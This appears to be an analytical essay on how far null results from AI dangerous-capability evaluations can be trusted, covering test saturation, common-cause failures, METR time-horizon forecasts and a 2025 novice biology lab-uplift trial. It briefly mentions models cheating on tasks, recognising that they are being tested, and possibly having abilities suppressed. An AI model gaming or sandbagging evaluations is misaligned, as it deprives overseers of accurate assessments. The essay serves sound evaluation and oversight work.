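A developer can also keep its threshold but lose the ability to test for it. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three out of five such tasks, its true success rate on them could be from about 15% to 95%. METR could still show that the model was very capable, but could not determine the upper limit of its ability. The same shortage of long tasks made METR's later measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol less reliable.

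Biology tests reached this point earlier. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On a harder set, designed so that web searches would not give away the answers, models then did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question. Leading models now score too high for such tests to provide much reassurance, but a high score is not clear evidence of danger. In the table of easy and hard tests, for example, an alarm from the easy test raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.9%.

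As automated tests saturate, evaluators rely more on human judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the Mythos 5.1 findings, emphasises how much the CB-2 conclusion depends on evaluations run with human experts. Expert ratings are harder to saturate than a question set, but they are slower to collect and harder for others to check.

Developers can write harder tasks, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Anthropic did this for AI research with CoBench, in which the model has to find the root cause of real problems from the company's past work. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

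This is a real null result, with a score clearly below the 85% threshold. But if progress on the test is steady, two or three more gains like Model 2's would be enough to reach it. Anthropic set the threshold by its own judgement, and diagnosing a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. A model might replace most of the staff before it scored 85%, or score 85% and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

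Anthropic has been open about the loss of confidence. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out its AI research threshold had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like, such as surveys of its own staff. By August it was even less confident, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The verdict was the same both times, so anyone who read only that would have missed the change.

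### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic said that improving test scores meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional".

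This reversed the burden of proof. Under the usual reading of a threshold, a company adds safeguards when its tests show that a model has crossed it, whereas under a precautionary classification, the company adds them unless the tests show that the model has not. The precautionary policy can be better because weak or saturated tests may never bring the probability of danger below 5%, the point at which safeguards were no longer worth adding in the earlier example.

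The exception has since become routine. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities without being sure that it did. OpenAI says it is "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which commits it to the safeguards without claiming that the models have the abilities.

A company has less reason to keep testing once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic says in its system card for Opus 5 that when it already has the required protections, finding out exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential", so it may discuss the question in less detail. It may also skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sound for the company's own decision, but a government planning its defences against biological attack still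 needs to know how much the models help. So does a developer about to publish the weights of a similar model, because filters would not protect the published model.

Precaution is easiest when it requires little of the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 instead of relying only on its subjective judgment that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. The policy then in force required a similar analysis for models that had crossed it, so the company did much of the required work without conceding that the model had crossed. Publishing a report is far less burdensome than pausing. OpenAI took a more disruptive precaution in August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capability.

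## What a run of null results adds

A developer usually has more than one null result, because its own testers repeat tests, outside evaluators run theirs, and each new model is tested again. Repeated tests of one model require a different calculation from single tests of successive models, because an unchanged model doesn't become more dangerous between tests, but a new model may be more capable than the one before it.

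### Many tests of one model

The company with a 10% prior has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, and we assume for simplicity that the test never flags a harmless one. One null result lowers the probability of danger to 2.2%. If each further test has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, five null results lower it to 0.004%.

In practice, tests often miss for the same reason. Five teams may all use too small a token budget, or the model may recognise all five tests. A single fault that makes several tests miss the same capability is a common-cause failure. Write b for the probability that such a fault is present, s for each test's sensitivity when it is absent, and n for the number of tests. Then, for a dangerous model:

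P(all n tests miss) = b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^n

The first term covers the case where the shared fault makes every test miss, and the second covers the case where there is no shared fault and each test misses separately. Extra tests shrink only the second term. If b is 0.2 and s is 0.8, one null result leaves a 3.8% probability of danger, two leave 2.5% and five leave 2.2%. No number of null results takes it below 2.17%, which is the probability a single null result would leave if there were no shared fault.

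A tester who knows how often one test misses can still badly misjudge five null results. In this example, a single test misses 36% of dangerous models. If the tester assumed that the five tests miss independently, they would put the remaining chance that the model is dangerous at 0.07%, about a thirtieth of the true figure.

For a company that would lose 100 by leaving a dangerous model unprotected, the first null result brings the probability of danger below 5%, so the other four don't change its decision about safeguards. If the loss is 1,000, safeguards are worth using whenever that probability is above 0.5%. Two independent null results would bring it below 0.5%, but no number of null results would if there is a 20% chance that the evaluations share a fault. The company would first have to reduce that chance to about 4.5%.

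After five null results, if the model is in fact dangerous, there is a 99.9% chance that the tests missed this because of the fault they share. A sixth test of the same kind would therefore add almost no information. A null result from a test that shares no fault with the first five would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 2.2% to 0.8%, even if that test also missed 36% of dangerous models.

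Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this kind of combination for safety-critical software, pairing a set of test runs without failures with a proof that the program matched its specification. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. The two lines of evidence are partly dependent, because an engineer who doubts the specification should also doubt the check that decides whether each test run was correct. Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a second line of evidence that entirely supports a safety claim leaves an expert less confident in it.

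Something similar could happen in AI testing. Suppose that after one null result the company gives its model a set of easy tasks, and the model scores zero. If the set-up works, 95% of harmless models and all dangerous ones would solve at least one task, but the shared fault would make any model score zero. The zero, which looks like a second null result, therefore mostly suggests that the set-up is broken, so the first result is less trustworthy too. The probability of danger rises from 3.8% to 8.5%, and the company should add safeguards.

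### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about flight-control programs, where a run of tests without a crash plays the part of a run of null results. Civil aircraft rules asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing could support such a claim. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of lasting another t hours:

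P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours, engineers would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior can make up for missing testing, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, engineers who need a typical life of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million before they begin.

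Some designers hoped to escape the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If they do fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as 1%.

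Testing can't easily show which figure is right. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together over 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not show one joint failure. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a less reliable program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence could explain.

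Littlewood and Strigini explain why versions of a program written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, even if the teams never speak to one another. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, the rest are more likely to get it wrong too. Likewise, a capability that is hard to draw out of a model should be hard for every evaluator, so if a developer and an outside tester both find nothing, that is weaker evidence than two independent null results would be.

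Cheaper testing does not remove this limit. By the time Littlewood and Strigini published their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), fast computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. Doubt then shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the check used to judge the results. Falling token prices will probably have the same effect on AI evaluations, since they allow more attempts without improving a faulty grader.

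### One null result for each new model

A developer might argue that its next model is probably safe because all its past models were. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for such arguments. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is about an 8% chance that the method fails on the eleventh product.

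Even that is too generous to an AI developer. The rule holds only if the products are alike and people know the earlier ones succeeded. But developers build each model to be more capable than the last, and a null result doesn't prove that the model was harmless.

Suppose instead that each new model has a 10% chance of being the first dangerous one, and that every model after the first dangerous one is dangerous too. The company tests each model once and gets a null result every time. The table compares this with repeated tests of one model.

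| Null results in a row | One model, separate misses | One model, 20% chance of a shared fault | Successive models, separate misses | Successive models, 20% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 28% |

If misses are independent, the probability that each successive model is dangerous despite its null result levels off at 2.8%, because each null result lowers the probability by about as much as the next model raises it. If the same fault may persist through every round, the probability keeps rising. The tenth model is then about seven times as likely to be dangerous as the first was, although most people would find ten null results more reassuring than one. The tests still help, because without them the probability for the tenth model would be 65%.

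The last column is pessimistic because testers change their tools and fix some faults between rounds. Years of public use without a disaster would also be some evidence that the earlier models were harmless, though good safeguards or a lack of capable attackers could produce the same record.

Bova and colleagues model a danger that rises gradually, so that the main question is how late the testers notice. They describe a set of tests by a function r(y), the test sensitivity at each level of danger y. Over a small step dy, the tests register the danger with probability r(y)dy, provided the model can reach that level. The testers' estimate ŷ, the highest level that any test registers, falls at or below a given level only if every test between that level and the model's true level, y*, misses. Multiplying all those chances of missing gives the estimator's distribution:

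F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y*

If sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y* − ŷ)). The average gap between the estimate and the truth, called the bias, starts near zero and grows until it settles at 1/k.

Their simplest example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and the models gain one level per round. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and the reported results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5.

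| | More sensitive tests (k = 2) | Less sensitive tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual underestimate of danger | 0.5 levels | 2 levels |
| Average delay in noticing a crossing | 0.5 rounds | 1.5 rounds |
| Chance of never noticing by level 10 | almost 0% | just under 10% |

Even the less sensitive tests usually catch the crossing, but only because they stay equally sensitive all the way up the scale. Bova and colleagues also try a case where sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had written harder tests. The chance of never noticing the crossing rises to 40% for the less sensitive tests and about 10% for the more sensitive ones. The average delay for the less sensitive tests falls slightly, to 1.27 rounds, but that average leaves out crossings that nobody notices. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past dangers could overrate them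 in the same way, by leaving out the dangers they missed.

Bova and colleagues assume that danger can be measured on a single scale, that tests give no false alarms, that an AI model always fails tests above its level, and that old results carry over to new models. Under these assumptions, only tests between the old model's level and the new model's level provide new evidence, so a small improvement between two models leaves few chances to detect any change.

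The derivation also assumes that missing a danger at one level doesn't change the chance of missing it at the next. A common-cause failure, where one fault affects the tests at every level, violates this assumption. The more sensitive tests have a 1.8% chance of missing a model two levels past the threshold, but a 20% chance of a shared fault raises that to 21%. Bova and colleagues expect their assumptions to fail in practice, and they did not manage to work out r(y) for any real set of tests. Their model is better for comparing ways of testing than for predicting how late a particular company would detect a danger.

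### How long a null result stays valid

Developers often want a null result to cover models they have not built yet. How long the result holds depends on how far measured ability is below the threshold and how fast ability grows. If the threshold is m times the measured ability, and ability doubles every d months, the null result holds for d × log₂(m) months. With a fourfold margin and a four-month doubling time, it holds for eight months.

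Estimates of the doubling time have been unstable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, a fourfold margin would last just over nine months instead of 16, although nobody had retested the original model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, even though the February estimate had looked reliable because leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

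The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, a fourfold margin would last less than nine months instead of 11.

Progress may also speed up while people are still relying on the null result. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that METR's November estimate put Anthropic's overall progress at about twice its historical rate. If a four-month doubling time was measured before the speed-up, the eight months would shrink to four. Recent trends probably already include some of the acceleration, so the true figure may be between four and eight months.

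The size of the margin is just as uncertain. Suppose a model's time horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval that extends to 5 hours 50 minutes. A threshold at four times the central estimate is less than twice the upper end of the interval. A cautious reader would therefore rely on the null result for about three and a half months instead of eight.

Some doublings of a time horizon are also bigger steps than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the formula suits recent models better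 than older ones.

A null result can become outdated without a new model release. Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks only after AISI received a newer version of the same model. Better agent software can also raise a model's ability after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, though the advantage has since narrowed.

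The months also count from the date of the test, not from when someone reads about it. METR warns that it may not measure a public model until some time after release, and that it skips some models.

### METR's six-month forecast

In November 2025, METR gave one of its null results an explicit period of validity. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by obtaining and defending the resources to run independently of people.

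METR's previous null result, for GPT-5, covered any further improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR replaced this limit with a calendar period, partly because the limit was circular. It amounted to saying that future models would be safe if they did not improve too much. With a calendar period, readers know when to stop relying on the result.

To project future time horizons, METR resampled its data many times, with each sample giving a plausible current time horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It moved each starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most other extrapolation methods would give less than 20 hours, and OpenAI gave it confidential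 information that it said supported this limit.

METR needed more judgement to conclude that a 20-hour limit meant "low risk". A model at that limit would still fail half the time on tasks that take an engineer 20 hours, and METR expected it to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. To speed up researchers tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because checking and correcting its code can easily take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy real work than on its tests.

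The forecast had less room for error than the central figures suggest. When METR dropped seven faulty tasks and counted the model's cheating as success, it got a time horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval up to 17.4 hours. METR called this still far from concerning. But the upper end of that interval, for an existing model, was higher than the forecast's worst case for the following April. At a doubling time of four months, that upper end would have passed 20 hours in less than a month.

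METR could not rule out a break in the trend from a major algorithmic advance or an unusually large increase in computing power, so its conclusion applied only if neither happened. It had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that the company had shared any tool known to improve performance drastically. Such assurances are a possible common-cause failure, because a false one can mislead evaluators in several evaluations in a row.

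The first sign of faster progress came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It had a time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The result still changed some minds. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

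Nobody can say with confidence whether OpenAI's own models stayed below 20 hours for the whole six months. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, just after the period ended, and its estimates fell on both sides of 20 hours depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

METR's broader conclusion has held up better. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is still far below a tenfold speed-up. However, that estimate is for a different company and measures overall progress, not how much faster researchers work.

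The 20-hour limit, however, held for little longer than the forecast was meant to cover. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the time horizon of OpenAI's best models doubled nearly four times in a year, or about once every three months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. But anyone still relying on the 2025 forecast after a year would have been trusting a limit that was half the time horizon of OpenAI's newest model.

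## A null result that moved expert estimates: the 2025 laboratory trial

The laboratory trial with 153 participants tested what novices could do with a model's help, whereas METR's forecast started from tests that a model takes by itself. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Another team asked forecasters to predict the outcome and estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak, then asked about the risk again once they knew the result. Few null results come with such a direct measure of how much they changed people's minds.

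### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. The trial gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

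Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and kept the steps separate. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which items on a long list of materials they needed. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

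Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. It was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

### What nine successes can show

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

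The result is this imprecise because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Since five people in the internet group finished, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

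These chances are the trial's sensitivity to effects of different sizes. The company in the earlier example needed a sensitivity above 0.55 for a null result to be useful. This trial's null result would not change the company's decision if it considered a doubling dangerous, but could if it considered only a tripling dangerous.

The counts of four and five are 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate. They are about 7 times as probable as under a tripling and 39 times as probable as under a fivefold increase. These ratios use, for each possible effect, the success rate without AI that best fits the counts. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect and strong evidence against a very large one.

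*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such studies: they should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, for example a fivefold increase. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the true effect lies within limits they chose beforehand. Even with so few completions, Active Site's trial had well over a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and its interval excludes one. But for a government worried about a doubling, the trial falls far short of the standard.

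### Signs of help short of completion

On single tasks, more people succeeded, and the AI group usually did better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
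| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that is significant on its own. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so a single positive result is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

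Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps. These results are far from independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. I still think 1.4 is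 a better guess at the effect than 0.79, because it is based on far more than nine completions.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the completion rate was low because the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each. But the internet group's three success rates multiply to 1.2%, while 6.6% of the group finished all three tasks. The same people tended to succeed at every task, partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. The same kind of dependence made it unreliable to multiply an AI agent's success rates across steps.

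The average novice is also a poor guide to the most able novices, who are the most likely to become dangerous. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped any type of participant more than others, but they could check this only for the cell task, where they had enough participants to detect only large differences.

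### How far the result moved forecasters

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial therefore refuted the median forecast for novices with AI, but it could not show whether AI had doubled a low success rate.

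The superforecasters came closest, predicting success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them, so the comparison is rough. Their main mistake was to overrate novices, since their two figures imply that AI improves the success rate by a factor of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. Companies that ask specialists how much a model would help a beginner should expect the same mistake, because people who find a procedure easy may forget how hard it is to learn.

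The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

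The result surprised most of the forecasters who read it. Their median risk estimate fell by a third, though nearly half of them did not change their estimates. The fall was not due to the trial alone, because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates.

A small change was reasonable. The 0.3% includes laboratory accidents and attacks unrelated to AI, and no trial of AI could rule those out. The question was also about 2028, when people will have much better models than the ones in the trial. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

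A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% matters to a decision-maker only if the right choice changes somewhere between those figures. The forecasters disagreed by far more than that in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but seeing one another's estimates may have narrowed it as much as the trial did.

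Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. Either result would more than double the typical estimate, whereas the null result lowered it by a third.

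Experts may respond even more strongly to what models can do on their own. In a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then found that models had already passed that test, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. The two studies used different questions and different respondents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if a set of AI abilities can multiply the estimate by five and a fivefold effect in a real laboratory only doubles it, experts may be reading too much into test scores.

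### Why a computer-based study found so much more

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted.

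The laboratory effect was probably much smaller than this, since even the upper end of its interval is below a threefold increase. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people can't learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

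Some biologists think this explanation is overrated. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that beginners can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that students traditionally learn from a mentor. Far fewer assembled DNA, even though part of that task is done entirely on a computer.

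Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined that part in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before starting in the laboratory, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

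If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest. Even so, bad advice could have hidden a substantial benefit on the one task where the AI group did worse.

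How long the null result lasts depends on which explanation is right. Better models might not help much if the barrier was hands-on skill, but if it was wrong advice, the result could change as soon as the advice improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which is important for beginners.

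Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, about 40% of the AI group never sent a photograph to the models whose uploads Hong and colleagues could track, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have been the quickest way to get advice. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone wouldn't have helped. This null result is also imprecise, because the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage.

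AI doesn't help with every problem at a computer either. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between people with AI, who scored 0.53, and people without it, who scored 0.58. Participants received the key scientific paper at the start, so the AI group had less to gain from a tool that finds information. Some of the models also refused to help, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section.

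### Novices, experts and newer models

Critics of novice trials argue that beginners are the wrong people to study. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. People with partial training can ask better questions and spot more of a model's errors, so AI may give them dangerous help long before it helps a complete beginner. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognize the danger years late.

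The objection is right about the trial's limits. The trial bears on thresholds for people with basic training, like Anthropic's CB-1, but hardly at all on CB-2. The novice result still has some value because novices vastly outnumber experts, and even a small rise in their success rate could add many capable people.

Trials with experts would be harder to run. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so a trial would need more of them or would have to compare each person's work with and without AI on similar tasks.

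The trial's success rates are an imperfect guide to how real novices would do, because some of its conditions made success easier than in a real attempt and others made it harder. Active Site supplied a laboratory and all the materials, which a person working in secret would have to obtain. But it also barred participants from asking anyone for help or studying the tasks outside sessions, and it stopped the trial after eight weeks, though a determined person could take much longer. METR notes that other people may also spend months building tools that make a new model more useful. Extra time and better tools would probably help people with AI more than people without it, but the other differences don't shift the comparison between the groups in an obvious direction.

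The trial's timing weakened the result more than any of this. It ran from late June to late August 2025. Four new frontier models came out during that period, and the AI group did not get GPT-5 until the seventh week. By the time Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the null result was already about older models when most people first read it.

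The delay was due more to labor than to money, since the work took four people more than a year of concentrated effort. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology question sets. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own association, provided part of the funding and commented on the design but had no authority over it. METR would like such trials to run on a regular schedule, with quicker tests for models released in between.

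Active Site has said that it will repeat the trial as models improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future studies, and thought such trials could find a larger effect. The forecasters expected little change. After learning the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. These predictions may prove too low, because they were made before the evidence about the models' mistakes came out. If they are right, a repeat of the same size will almost certainly produce another null result. A null result would be likely even if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success, because a trial that small fails to detect a doubling nearly two times out of three.

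## What a report must contain for a null result to be usable

Hong and colleagues published enough about their laboratory trial for outsiders to work out how large an effect it could have missed. AI companies often publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, gives this overall verdict on AI research: "In AI Self-Improvement, Astra does not reach our High threshold."

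To act on a finding of "no dangerous capability," a reader has to turn it into a probability of danger. This requires the test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which depend on details that only the testers know. With a 10% prior and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the same null result leaves a 0.6% probability of danger if the sensitivity was 0.95, and 9.5% if it was 0.1.

A reader can calculate the value of the missing details. Suppose a government faces the same choice as the company in the earlier example, and thinks the test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. If it never learns which, the test is worth 0.475. If the report shows which is correct, the government can rely on a null result only if the sensitivity is 0.8. The test is then worth 1.19 on average, two and a half times as much.

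### A one-line verdict rewritten

Suppose a company announces, "Model X is below our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks." The table below expands that statement into an entry a reader could use. The company, model and all figures are invented.

| Item | Invented entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model breaks into a well-defended company network, given only the goal | The null result doesn't cover help to a human hacker |
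| Result that would have crossed it | One complete break-in. We fixed this on 2 March, before testing | The company did not pick the mark after seeing the scores |
| Result and uncertainty | No break-ins in 300 attempts, 30 on each of 10 simulated networks | The success rate is below 1% if all attempts are independent, but only below 26% if each network counts once |
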